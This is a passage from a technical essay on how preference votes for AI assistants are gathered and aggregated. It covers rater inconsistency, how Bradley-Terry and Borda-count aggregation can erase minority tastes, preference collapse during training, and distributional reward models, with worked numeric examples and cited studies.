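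A rater who changes an answer isn't necessarily careless. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar pairs of AI responses were. They gave the top score in 46 of 48 cases where the responses were identical, so they were paying attention. Yet when they rated a pair a second time, they gave the same score for overall similarity in only 16 of 24 cases.

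Having raters label items twice might also separate taste from ambiguity. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an item is subjective if raters disagree with each other but not with themselves, and ambiguous or difficult if they also disagree with themselves. In the study, 16 people labelled 200 contested items from four language tasks, including offensive language and sentiment, and labelled them again two weeks later. Raters repeated their own answer 74% of the time, and two different raters agreed 67% of the time. Two experts then classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications were not significantly related to the agreement rates. The experts' chance-corrected agreement with each other was only 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task, so either the proposal is wrong or their classifications were too unreliable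 to test it.

### Asking for reasons and checking them

A rater who votes for the detailed answer because "the short one leaves out the dose" has made a claim that someone can check. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built on this idea, for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four raters labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, each rater judged whether every reason, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had given it still accepted their own reason.

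In one item, a text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and four raters judged whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. One said yes, but all four later rejected that rater's reason. Another said that the text contradicts the claim and later rejected their own reason, though two others accepted it. The remaining two said that the text gives no upper limit, and all four accepted this reason.

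When raters checked their own reasons, the number of different labels across the dataset fell from 878 to 749, or from 1.76 to 1.50 per item. By this standard, about 15% of the labels were errors, but much of the variation remained. Using the other raters' verdicts instead left 642 labels. For matters of taste, a rater's own verdict is safer, because people who dislike long answers may reject another rater's "I wanted more detail" as a bad reason when it only reflects a different taste.

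Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgments to find out whether the remaining disagreement came from the items or from the raters. Some raters were much stricter than others, and some pairs accepted each other's reasons more often than their general strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence of stable differences in interpretation. The evidence is weak because there were only four raters, and the pairs included each rater judging their own reasons, so some of the pattern may be people accepting what they wrote. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that raters may also agree because they share a shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences.

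Raters' reasons can also reveal differences between them when their labels agree. In about 13% of the items in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), raters gave the same label but understood the text differently.

### Clarifying the request

If a request is ambiguous, a developer can add the missing detail and collect new votes. Suppose the request now says that the user has an exam tomorrow and can't sleep, and the vote shifts from 60-40 to 95-5. Most of the original split then came from raters interpreting the request differently. If the vote stays at 60-40, a difference of taste becomes a more likely explanation. The added detail should describe the user's situation, not tell raters what to value. An instruction to prefer short answers would also produce agreement, but only because raters had stopped reporting their own preferences.

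The evidence on clarification comes from classification and is mixed. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in which giving raters a definition did little to improve agreement. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the confusion before rewriting anything. They broke a judgment about sales documents into nine yes-or-no questions and counted the votes on each. The disagreement was concentrated in a few questions, so a developer can start with those. But the counts can't show whether a question is badly worded or whether people legitimately differ about it.

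### Looking for raters who dissent together

When raters disagree because of taste, the same people tend to be in the minority each time, whereas random mistakes are made by different people each time. If four of ten raters dissented at random on each of ten requests, the chance of the same four dissenting every time would be less than one in 10²⁰.

Ivey and colleagues use this pattern in NUTMEG, which modifies the Dawid-Skene approach to allow one true answer per group of raters instead of one for everybody. Each rater gives their group's answer with some probability, which measures their reliability, and otherwise answers out of personal habit. In the example with ten raters, the four who like detail would form a group with its own answers and score as highly on reliability as the other six.

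Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, with 150 raters split 80 to 20 into two groups, 500 items and five votes per item. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid-Skene and majority voting became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of each rater's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one true answer. But the simulation followed NUTMEG's assumptions that the groups are known and that everyone within a group holds the same opinion. Among real raters, a person whose taste differs from their group's would still look unreliable.

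### What the tests cost and what they miss

| Test | Cost | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same rater again | A second vote after days or weeks. Only 16 of the 30 people who began Abercrombie and colleagues' study finished it | A misunderstanding the rater still has the second time |
| Ask for reasons and check them | About 41 hours per rater for 500 items in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study | A false belief the rater still holds, or a plausible reason for a careless vote |
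| Clarify the request | New wording and a new set of votes for each version | Careless votes, and errors that have nothing to do with the wording |
| Look for shared dissent | Many votes per rater, and in NUTMEG each rater's group | A mistake that a whole group makes |

A developer can pool similar items, as Gordon and colleagues did, so that only a sample needs a second vote. Combining the tests catches more mistakes, but not all of them. Suppose four raters wrongly believe that alcohol improves sleep. They vote for the response that recommends a drink before bed, vote for it again two weeks later, stand by their reason, and dissent together on every similar pair. Someone would have to check their belief against medical evidence to find that their votes reflect a mistake rather than a taste.

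## When does averaging over taste erase minority preferences?

Even if a developer removes every mistake from the votes, so that only differences of taste remain, they still have to give each response one score, which averages over people who want different things. Sometimes this harms the minority very little. In other cases, the minority's preferred response gets a slightly lower score, and training the assistant on that score removes the response almost completely.

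### Three ways to average

Suppose raters rank three responses to the request for sleep advice. Response A is a single sentence, B is a short list and C is a long plan. The 60% of raters who like brevity rank them A, B, C. The other 40% find a single sentence too thin and rank them B, C, A.

A majority vote settles each pair separately. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so A wins.

A mean rating also depends on how much people like each response. Suppose the 60% rate A, B and C at 9, 5 and 2 out of 10, and the 40% rate them at 4, 7 and 6. The averages are 7.0, 5.8 and 3.6, so A wins again. If the 40% instead give A a 0 and B a 10, A averages 5.4 and B averages 7.0, so B wins even though no rater's ranking has changed.

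A Bradley-Terry model fit to all the pairs ranks B first, whatever the ratings are. With A's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but 60% prefer A.

B wins because the fit follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others. A gets 60% against each rival, so it averages 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70%. If the developer removes C, A beats B by 60% to 40%.

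| Method | Winner among A, B and C | Winner without C |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | A | A |
| Mean rating | A or B, depending on the ratings | The same as with C |
| Bradley-Terry fit | B | A |

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same structure, in which three of five people like blue best but red wins.

B may be a reasonable choice, since every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those with narrow majority support and strong opposition. A Bradley-Terry fit can therefore protect a minority from the majority's favourite, but here that protection depends on C, which no rater ranks first.

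### The Borda theorem and its limits

A rater's identity is an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry fit averages over hidden context by Borda count. For any two responses a and b,

r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b)

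where r is the fitted score and BC is the average probability of winning against the other responses. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists. The paper's average includes a tie between each response and itself. This changes the Borda counts of A, B and C to 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30, but not their order.

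The proof follows from the gradient of the soft-label loss, which for each pair is the predicted share of votes minus the observed share. A response's score affects every pair it appears in, so training stops changing the score when these differences add up to zero. In the example, the model predicts that A gets 42% of the votes against B and 78% against C. The observed share is 60% in both cases, so the errors cancel. Since raising a response's score raises all its predicted shares, the response with the higher average share of wins must have the higher score.

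DPO, which trains without a separate reward model, produces the same ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) showed that the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

If the developer doesn't sample responses uniformly, the Borda count weights each rival by how often it appears. In the example, B wins if C makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and A wins if C makes up less. Shirali and colleagues give a more sensitive case with two equally common types of user, in which raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first. Collecting more votes doesn't stop the result from depending on how the developer samples responses.

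Near-copies have a similar effect. Suppose a language model generates four paraphrases of A for every B and C, and raters split evenly between the paraphrases. C then makes up one in six responses, so A wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but someone has to decide how to measure resemblance.

Taking the majority vote on each pair before fitting the model also changes the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each response beats. In this example, A beats two, B beats one and C beats none. Hard labels therefore favour A, the majority's first choice, over the compromise that wins with soft labels.

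The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If more than a third of the people who like brevity falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall below 0.6 and A would win.

A real reward model can't set each response's score independently, because it uses the same parameters to score all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward model can score one response below another even though every rater prefers the first. A real model may therefore not reproduce the ranking that the votes favour under the Borda count.

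### Votes that leave out what is at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that including this information costs 80% of students 1 unit of utility each, because it wastes a little of their time. The other 20% gain 20 units each, because they learn how to pay for college. The average student gains

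0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units

Including the information would get the higher mean rating. But 80% of students vote against it, so a Bradley-Terry fit scores it 1.39 points below the alternative. The votes would be the same if each student in the minority gained only 2 units, but the average student would then lose 0.4 units.

The same votes can come from a population that gains on average or from one that loses, so no method can tell the two populations apart from the votes alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method that outputs a single set of scores always recovers the order of average utility. A Bradley-Terry fit can get this order wrong even when the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair. In the first set of ratings for A, B and C, for example, both the averages and the majorities rank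 A above B above C, but the fit puts B first.

The fit does recover the order of average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each response. The difference between two such deviations is equally likely to favour either response, so the response with the higher average wins more than half the votes. It also does better against any third response than the other does, which gives it a higher Borda count. The proof also assumes that small differences between deviations are possible, which is true for normal and uniform distributions.

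Style preferences can easily break this condition. A person who likes one short answer more than average will probably like other short answers more too, so the deviations aren't independent. In the Pell Grant example, the grant information matters a great deal to some students, while other content matters a little to everyone, so the deviations don't follow the same distribution.

Votes still carry some information about intensity if people vote inconsistently when they care little. Suppose each student follows a personal Bradley-Terry model with the utilities above. A student who loses 1 unit would still vote for the grant information 27% of the time, and a student who gains 20 would almost always vote for it. The total share in favour would then be 42% instead of 20%, which is closer to the right answer but still short of a majority.

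Researchers measure the damage with distortion, the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best policy and that of the policy learned from votes. A distortion of 2 means that people could be twice as well off on average. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one vote per person:

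(k/2) × (e^k + 1)/(e^k − 1)

Utilities here run from 0 to 1, and k measures how reliably people vote for the response they prefer. The limit rises from 1.08 at k = 1 to 5.0 at k = 10. The worst case gets worse as voters become more reliable because someone who barely cares then votes the same way as someone who cares a lot.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a policy whose responses no other policy can beat in a majority vote. The usual reward-model procedure does worse. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that its distortion has no upper bound if the developer doesn't draw the compared responses independently from one distribution.

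A guarantee for the whole population doesn't protect each group within it. Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated vote per person for training and separate ratings to measure satisfaction. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, so it could have been 28% more satisfied with the mix of coffees that suited it best. A method that gave different groups different mixes reduced that distortion to 1.08.

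Ignoring intensity can also be defended. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count averages a response's percentile across raters' own rankings, so no rater can move a response further than from the bottom of their ranking to the top, however strongly they feel. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters may also exaggerate if stronger feelings count for more. I find this limit reasonable for irritation at a long answer, but hard to defend when the minority needs the information to pay for college.

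### Tastes with two peaks

Suppose half of an assistant's users want answers of 100 words and half want 300. Each user's utility is 1 at their ideal length m and falls away on both sides in a Gaussian curve:

u(x) = exp(−(x − m)²/(2s²))

The width s measures how tolerant people are of other lengths. The average of the two curves peaks at the compromise of 200 words only if the ideal lengths are at most 2s apart. If they are further apart, the average has two peaks with a dip at 200 words.

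| Tolerance | Utility at 200 words | Utility at 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| s = 120 | 0.71 for everyone | 1.00 for one half, 0.25 for the other, average 0.62 |
| s = 50 | 0.14 for everyone | 1.00 for one half, almost 0 for the other, average 0.50 |

The average favours a compromise that suits everyone fairly well when users are tolerant, but when they are intolerant it favours giving one half what they want and the other half almost nothing. Because the two halves are the same size, a few extra users on either side would determine which half gets what it wants.

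Pairwise votes don't show whether a compromise is acceptable to most people or suits nobody. Suppose half of people want answers of about 100 words, half want about 300, and everyone votes for the length closer to their ideal. Answers of 100, 200 and 300 words then split every comparison evenly, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score, even if nobody is satisfied with the 200-word answer.

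A small group with moderate tastes can then decide the result. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of user who rate summaries. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count. Its lead is very small, because the paper assumes that voters are inconsistent, and the medium summary wins only 50.3% of the votes against either rival. If everyone always voted for the summary they liked better, the medium summary would win two-thirds.

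Shirali and colleagues also looked for this pattern in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned toward neither party, then ranked the four answers. The Borda count put the third answer on the scale first, although each group ranked it second or third. Ranking by average utility put "not at all likely" first. The two rules can therefore disagree on realistic divisions of opinion, but the utilities came from a model of the survey answers, and the survey did not ask people to judge an assistant's responses.

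### The same losers or different ones

Suppose an assistant has many users and follows the majority on ten style choices, each of which splits them 60 to 40. As in the earlier example with ten requests, the same users could be in the minority every time, or the minority could change from one choice to the next.

If tastes on the ten choices are independent, 99.4% of users lose at least once. About 5% lose seven or more times, and only one in 10,000 loses all ten. If tastes are perfectly correlated, the same 40% lose all ten and everyone else loses none. In both cases, users get the option they prefer on an average of six of the ten choices.

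Real tastes probably fall somewhere between. If ρ is the correlation between a person's positions on any two choices, the variance in the number of losses is

2.4 × (1 + 9ρ)

The standard deviation is 1.5 losses at ρ = 0, 2.6 at ρ = 0.2 and 4.9 at ρ = 1. So even a modest correlation makes the distribution of losses much less even, and its effect grows with the number of choices.

A developer can estimate ρ by asking each rater about two of the choices. If tastes are independent, 16% of raters will be in the minority on both, and if they are perfectly correlated, 40% will. More generally, Halpern and colleagues report that one vote per rater is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, but two votes per rater are enough under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences.

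*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated a persistent division among 60 artificial raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single reward model trained on all their votes matched the preferences of the best-served group on 56.2% of comparisons and those of the other two groups on 41.2% and 40.3%. Training separate models on clusters of similar votes raised all three figures to between 63% and 74%.

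The paper attributes the gap to a majority dominating two minorities, but the three groups were the same size. The single model also agreed with only 46.9% of votes overall, worse than chance, so a poor model may explain some of the gap. The simulation is consistent with pooling hurting people with persistent tastes, but it's weak evidence of how much it hurts them.

### How training enlarges a small lead

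A score gap of 0.41 for a 60 to 40 split seems to preserve the minority's view. Whether the assistant does so depends on the next step, in which the developer trains the policy π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref, the reference policy, is the starting model, and a larger β keeps π closer to it. The best possible policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call this policy π* and solve the formula for r(y). Substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z − β × KL(π, π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

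With two possible responses, the trained policy's odds of giving the first are the reference policy's odds times exp(reward gap/β). If the reference policy is equally likely to give either response and the rewards fit the soft label exactly, these odds equal the vote odds raised to the power 1/β, as in conservative DPO.

| Vote | Majority response at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
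| 51 to 49 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98.3% | Almost 100% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | Almost 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the assistant in the Pell Grant example would mention the grant about once in a million answers.

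With more than two responses, even β = 1 doesn't reproduce people's first choices. If the reference policy picked A, B and C equally often, optimising for their fitted scores would produce B in 51% of answers, A in 38% and C in 11%, although C is nobody's favourite. At β = 0.1, B would make up 95% of answers and A, the first choice of 60% of raters, less than 5%.

The minority response keeps some probability, but it can be too little to be useful. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives every response some probability if the reference policy does, and describes this as avoiding collapse. A person who asks a few questions a day would probably never see a response with a probability of one in a million.

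Without the KL term, the majority response gets all the probability, however small its lead. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko et al., 2024) describes three types of people, each about a third of the population, whose combined votes form a cycle with no overall winner. Maximising the reward picks a single response, and a tiny change in the size of one group switches the choice to another.

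### Research on preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, used the term "preference collapse" for this near disappearance of less popular responses. They focused on the reference policy, which can cause collapse even at β = 1 and with a perfect reward model. A lopsided reference policy can also suppress what the majority wants. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the concise answer, but the reference policy gives the detailed one nine times as often. At β = 1, the trained policy gives the concise answer only 14% of the time.

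Xiao and colleagues compared pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference policies usually made one response vastly more probable than the other, while the reward models' predictions were more even. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length is a cause, since each extra word lowers the probability of an exact text. The gap in probability probably overstates the loss for users, because there are many ways to write a long answer, so long answers may still be common overall.

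Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL term with a reward for variety, so that the policy's probabilities match the reward model's. On its own, this made OPT-1.3B produce unnatural text, so they applied it only to responses that the reference policy finds reasonably likely. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, where zero is a perfect match. The average response also grew from 108 to 254 tokens (words or parts of words), which is a serious side effect if users disagree about length. The experiments did not test whether the policy matches the preferences of a divided group of people.

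Slocum and colleagues split the KL term into two parts, one that rewards variety with weight α and one that keeps the policy close to the reference with weight β. For two responses, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer y. Ordinary training has α = β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0.1 keeps the vote shares as they are and greatly weakens the reference policy's influence. In the example with a nine-to-one reference policy, the concise answer would appear 55% of the time.

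Slocum and colleagues tested the method on a version of Mistral-7B, another small language model. It gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a model's output more random. But the best results came from values of α between ordinary training and full proportionality, because quality fell when the outputs became too varied. They suggest that noise in the votes is one reason, since favouring the majority also filters out mistakes. Proportional training therefore depends on how well the developer can separate differences in taste from errors.

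Slocum and colleagues attribute collapse to the KL term, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse comes from maximising average reward and that the KL term only counteracts it. The policy formula supports the second view when the reference policy is even, since a larger β moves the result back toward an even split. If the reference policy is lopsided, a larger β can instead preserve the imbalance.

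The 2026 paper proposes dividing each reward by the response's current probability, which makes the policy's probabilities proportional to the rewards. That wouldn't work directly with Bradley-Terry scores, because their zero point is arbitrary and the proportions would depend on it.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason why real training may reduce variety more than the formula predicts. In tasks where an answer is either valid or not, training tends toward policies that concentrate on a narrow set of valid answers when β is small and the model can't represent the ideal policy. The same could happen with matters of taste, but the paper doesn't test them.

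Collapse matters less if people whose favourite response loses still find the winner acceptable. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, the response in one of the three positions was the most accepted on only 14 of 107 prompts, but at least two of three raters accepted it on 73. An assistant that always gave the most accepted response would offer less variety but disappoint only the people who find that response unacceptable.

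### Conditions for harmless averaging

The conditions in the table can fail separately. For example, a compromise that everyone likes can survive a small β. Even when a preference is mild, the total loss can be large if the same people lose every time.

| Condition | Averaging does little harm when | Averaging can erase a preference when | Data needed to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | Winners and losers care about equally | A minority loses much more than each member of the majority gains | Ratings or other evidence of intensity |
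| Variation across responses | Personal deviations are independent and follow the same distribution | One response matters far more to some people, or one taste affects many responses | Several ratings from each person |
| Distance between ideals | Two equal groups have ideals at most 2s apart | The ideals are further apart, so a compromise suits neither group | Ratings of intermediate responses |
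| Who loses | Different people lose on different choices | The same people lose repeatedly | At least two linked votes per rater |
| Compared responses | The ranking stays the same when the developer changes the sample | Extra rivals or paraphrases change the winner | Fits to several samples of responses |
| Training | The policy keeps both responses common, or nearly everyone accepts the winner | A small β or a lopsided reference policy makes one response rare | The trained assistant's own responses |

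## How does a reward model predict a spread of preferences?

Suppose half of the raters score a response 5 out of 5 and the other half score it 1, while everyone scores a second response 3. Both responses average 3 and a vote between them splits evenly, so an ordinary reward model gives them the same score. That score doesn't show that raters disagree about the first response and agree about the second. A distributional reward model can distinguish the two cases because it outputs a spread of scores for each response.

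In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions of distributional preference learning. In one, the reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score, and in the other it predicts a probability for each of several score levels.

### A mean and a variance

The mean-variance model uses a normal curve, with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, to describe the scores that different people would give response A. Imagine drawing one score from A's curve and one from B's. The difference between them also follows a normal curve, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B², so the probability that A gets the higher score is

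P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The loss for a vote for A is the negative logarithm of this probability:

L = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

If A has the higher mean and a rater votes for A, training widens the gap between the means and narrows the spreads. A vote for B does the opposite. When 60% of raters vote for A, the loss is lowest if the fraction inside Φ is 0.253, for example with a gap of 0.36 and two standard deviations of 1.

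The formula assumes that the two draws are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose half of the raters are strict and give A a 2 and B a 1, while the other half are lenient and give A a 5 and B a 4. Every rater prefers A. But the means are 3.5 and 2.5 and both standard deviations are 1.5, so the model predicts that only 68% do.

### Probabilities over score levels

For the categorical model, the developer chooses n evenly spaced score levels, u₁ to uₙ. The model predicts p(uᵢ | A), the probability that a rater would give A the level uᵢ. The loss for a vote for A is

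L = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | A) × p(uⱼ | B) × w(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where w is 1 if uᵢ is the higher level, 0 if it is the lower one, and 1/2 if the two are equal. Suppose the model gives the concise answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2, and gives the detailed answer equal chances of a 3 and a 4. The concise answer scores 4 against 3 with probability 0.3, which is a win, and 4 against 4 with probability 0.3, which counts as half a win. The predicted share of votes is 0.45, and a vote for the concise answer has a loss of 0.80.

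This model can represent a love-or-hate response exactly, by giving levels 1 and 5 a probability of one half each. A normal curve has only one peak, so even with the correct mean of 3 and standard deviation of 2, it puts 38% of raters between 2 and 4, where there are none, and another 32% outside the scale. The table shows how this affects the predicted votes when the love-or-hate response competes with one that everyone scores the same.

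| Everyone's score for the rival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real share for the love-or-hate response (ties count half) | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Categorical model | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Normal curve, standard deviation 2 | 84% | 69% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| Normal curve, standard deviation 20 | 54% | 52% | 50% | 48% | 46% |

People who love the response choose it over a rival scored 4 as readily as over one scored 2, so its share of choices stays at 50%. The normal curve predicts that this share falls steadily as the rival's score rises. A much larger standard deviation flattens the decline, but then the predictions for rivals scored 1 and 5 are too close to 50%.

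Categories are also limited, because the model can't describe a spread more finely than the levels the developer chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids both limits by generating scores instead of describing a curve. Its model starts from random noise and turns it into a score in several steps, using a language model's internal representation of the request and response. Repeating this gives a sample of scores that can have any number of peaks. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the samples had more separate peaks where the raters disagreed more.

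A flexible model still depends on its training data. For datasets that record only which of two responses a rater chose, Wang and colleagues set the target score at 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. The model could then predict a score distribution with two peaks for a mediocre response that beats weak rivals and loses to strong ones, even if every rater agrees that it is mediocre.

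### What the spread is a spread of

A wide spread can also mean that the model has seen too little data. *RewardUQ* (2026) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible randomness in the data and here includes differences between raters, from epistemic uncertainty, which is the model's lack of knowledge. More votes reduce only the epistemic kind. Siththaranjan and colleagues intended their method to capture the effects of hidden context, such as who the rater is, rather than those of scarce data.

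An ordinary Bradley-Terry model measures neither kind of uncertainty for a single response. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), developers can estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several reward models (an ensemble) or by treating the weights in the model's last layer as uncertain. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data. For a typical response, the variance of their scores was above 3. The gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied substantially, so the models differed by more than a constant. These differences don't measure disagreement among people, since all ten models learned from the same votes.

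Combining the two methods can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a developer trains three mean-variance models and scores the same response with each. The total variance is the average of their predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means.

| Predictions of the three models | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, standard deviations of 2 | 4.00 | 0.01 | Raters are divided |
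| Means of 1, 3 and 5, standard deviations of 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.67 | The models lack data |

"Reward uncertainty" has different meanings in different papers. *RewardUQ* makes the more common assumption that each response has one true score and that all the randomness is in the votes. A spread in the predicted score then reflects only uncertainty in estimating that score. In the mean-variance model, the score itself varies.

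Even with unlimited data, the spread a reward model learns from votes may not match the spread of raters' tastes. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out which populations could produce a given split when raters must choose one response and vote anonymously. A 60 to 40 split could come from stable differences in taste, from inconsistent raters, or from the forced choice itself. For example, if 80% of raters have no preference and choose at random, and the other 20% prefer the concise answer, the detailed answer gets 40% of the votes even though nobody prefers it.

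As in the methods for telling taste from inconsistency, the missing information comes from asking the same rater twice. If votes count as +1 and −1, the persistent part of the disagreement is

τ = 2 × (D_different − D_same)

where D_different is how often two different raters disagree and D_same is how often a rater disagrees with their own earlier vote. With a 60 to 40 split, D_different is 0.48. If raters never change their answers, τ is 0.96, the maximum for this split, and if they change them 20% of the time, τ is 0.56. A "no preference" option shows how many raters had been choosing at random. Saravanan and colleagues tested their formulas only on synthetic data built to match their assumptions, but the ambiguity in anonymous votes affects real data too.

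### The 2023 test on mixed objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried their method on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. A hidden coin toss changed the value of only the options numbered 0.8 or higher. The models correctly predicted wide spreads only for those options.

They then used comparisons of an assistant's responses collected by Anthropic. In half of the data, raters chose the more helpful response, and in the other half, the more harmless one. A model trained on both halves doesn't know which instruction the rater followed, so the instruction is hidden context. To measure its effect, the researchers used explained variance:

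r² = (variance of the predicted means)/(variance of the predicted means + average predicted variance)

If the means have a variance of 4 across responses and the average variance within a response is 1, r² is 0.8. A lower r² means that a larger share of the variation comes from factors missing from the model's input.

| Training data | r², mean-variance model | r², categorical model |
|---|---|---|
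| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected the mixture without labels for the two halves. But the halves differed in objective rather than in people's tastes. A refusal to help with a dangerous request is harmless and unhelpful, so the same person could prefer it under one instruction and reject it under the other. Differences over length or tone may be smaller and harder to detect. r² also depends heavily on the form of the model. On the helpfulness data alone, it was 0.89 for one model and 0.63 for the other, so a single value is weak evidence of how divided people are.

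### Split votes in two preference datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies disagreement among real raters in two datasets that are normally published in aggregated form. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, judging one slightly or significantly better, or the two tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

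They counted a pair as split if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. A pair can count as split even when most people prefer the same response. If 10% of people prefer the other one, four raters will disagree about 34% of the time. A single dissenter could also have made a mistake.

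To find the causes of the splits, Zhang and colleagues developed a set of categories from 100 split pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more split pairs from each dataset, and a pair could have several causes.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
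| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Raters also disagreed over two different refusals in 20% of MultiPref's split pairs. In one pair where they disagreed over length, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long.

These results suggest that style causes more disagreement than error does. The estimates are rough, because a share of 40% among 50 pairs has a standard error of about 7 points. The researchers also inferred the causes by reading the responses rather than asking the raters. A large difference in length is easy to notice, but it may not have decided the vote.

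### How ordinary reward models handle split pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and another on every rater's vote, both based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model. For each model, the table shows the average predicted probability that a rater would choose the response the model scored higher.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
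|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
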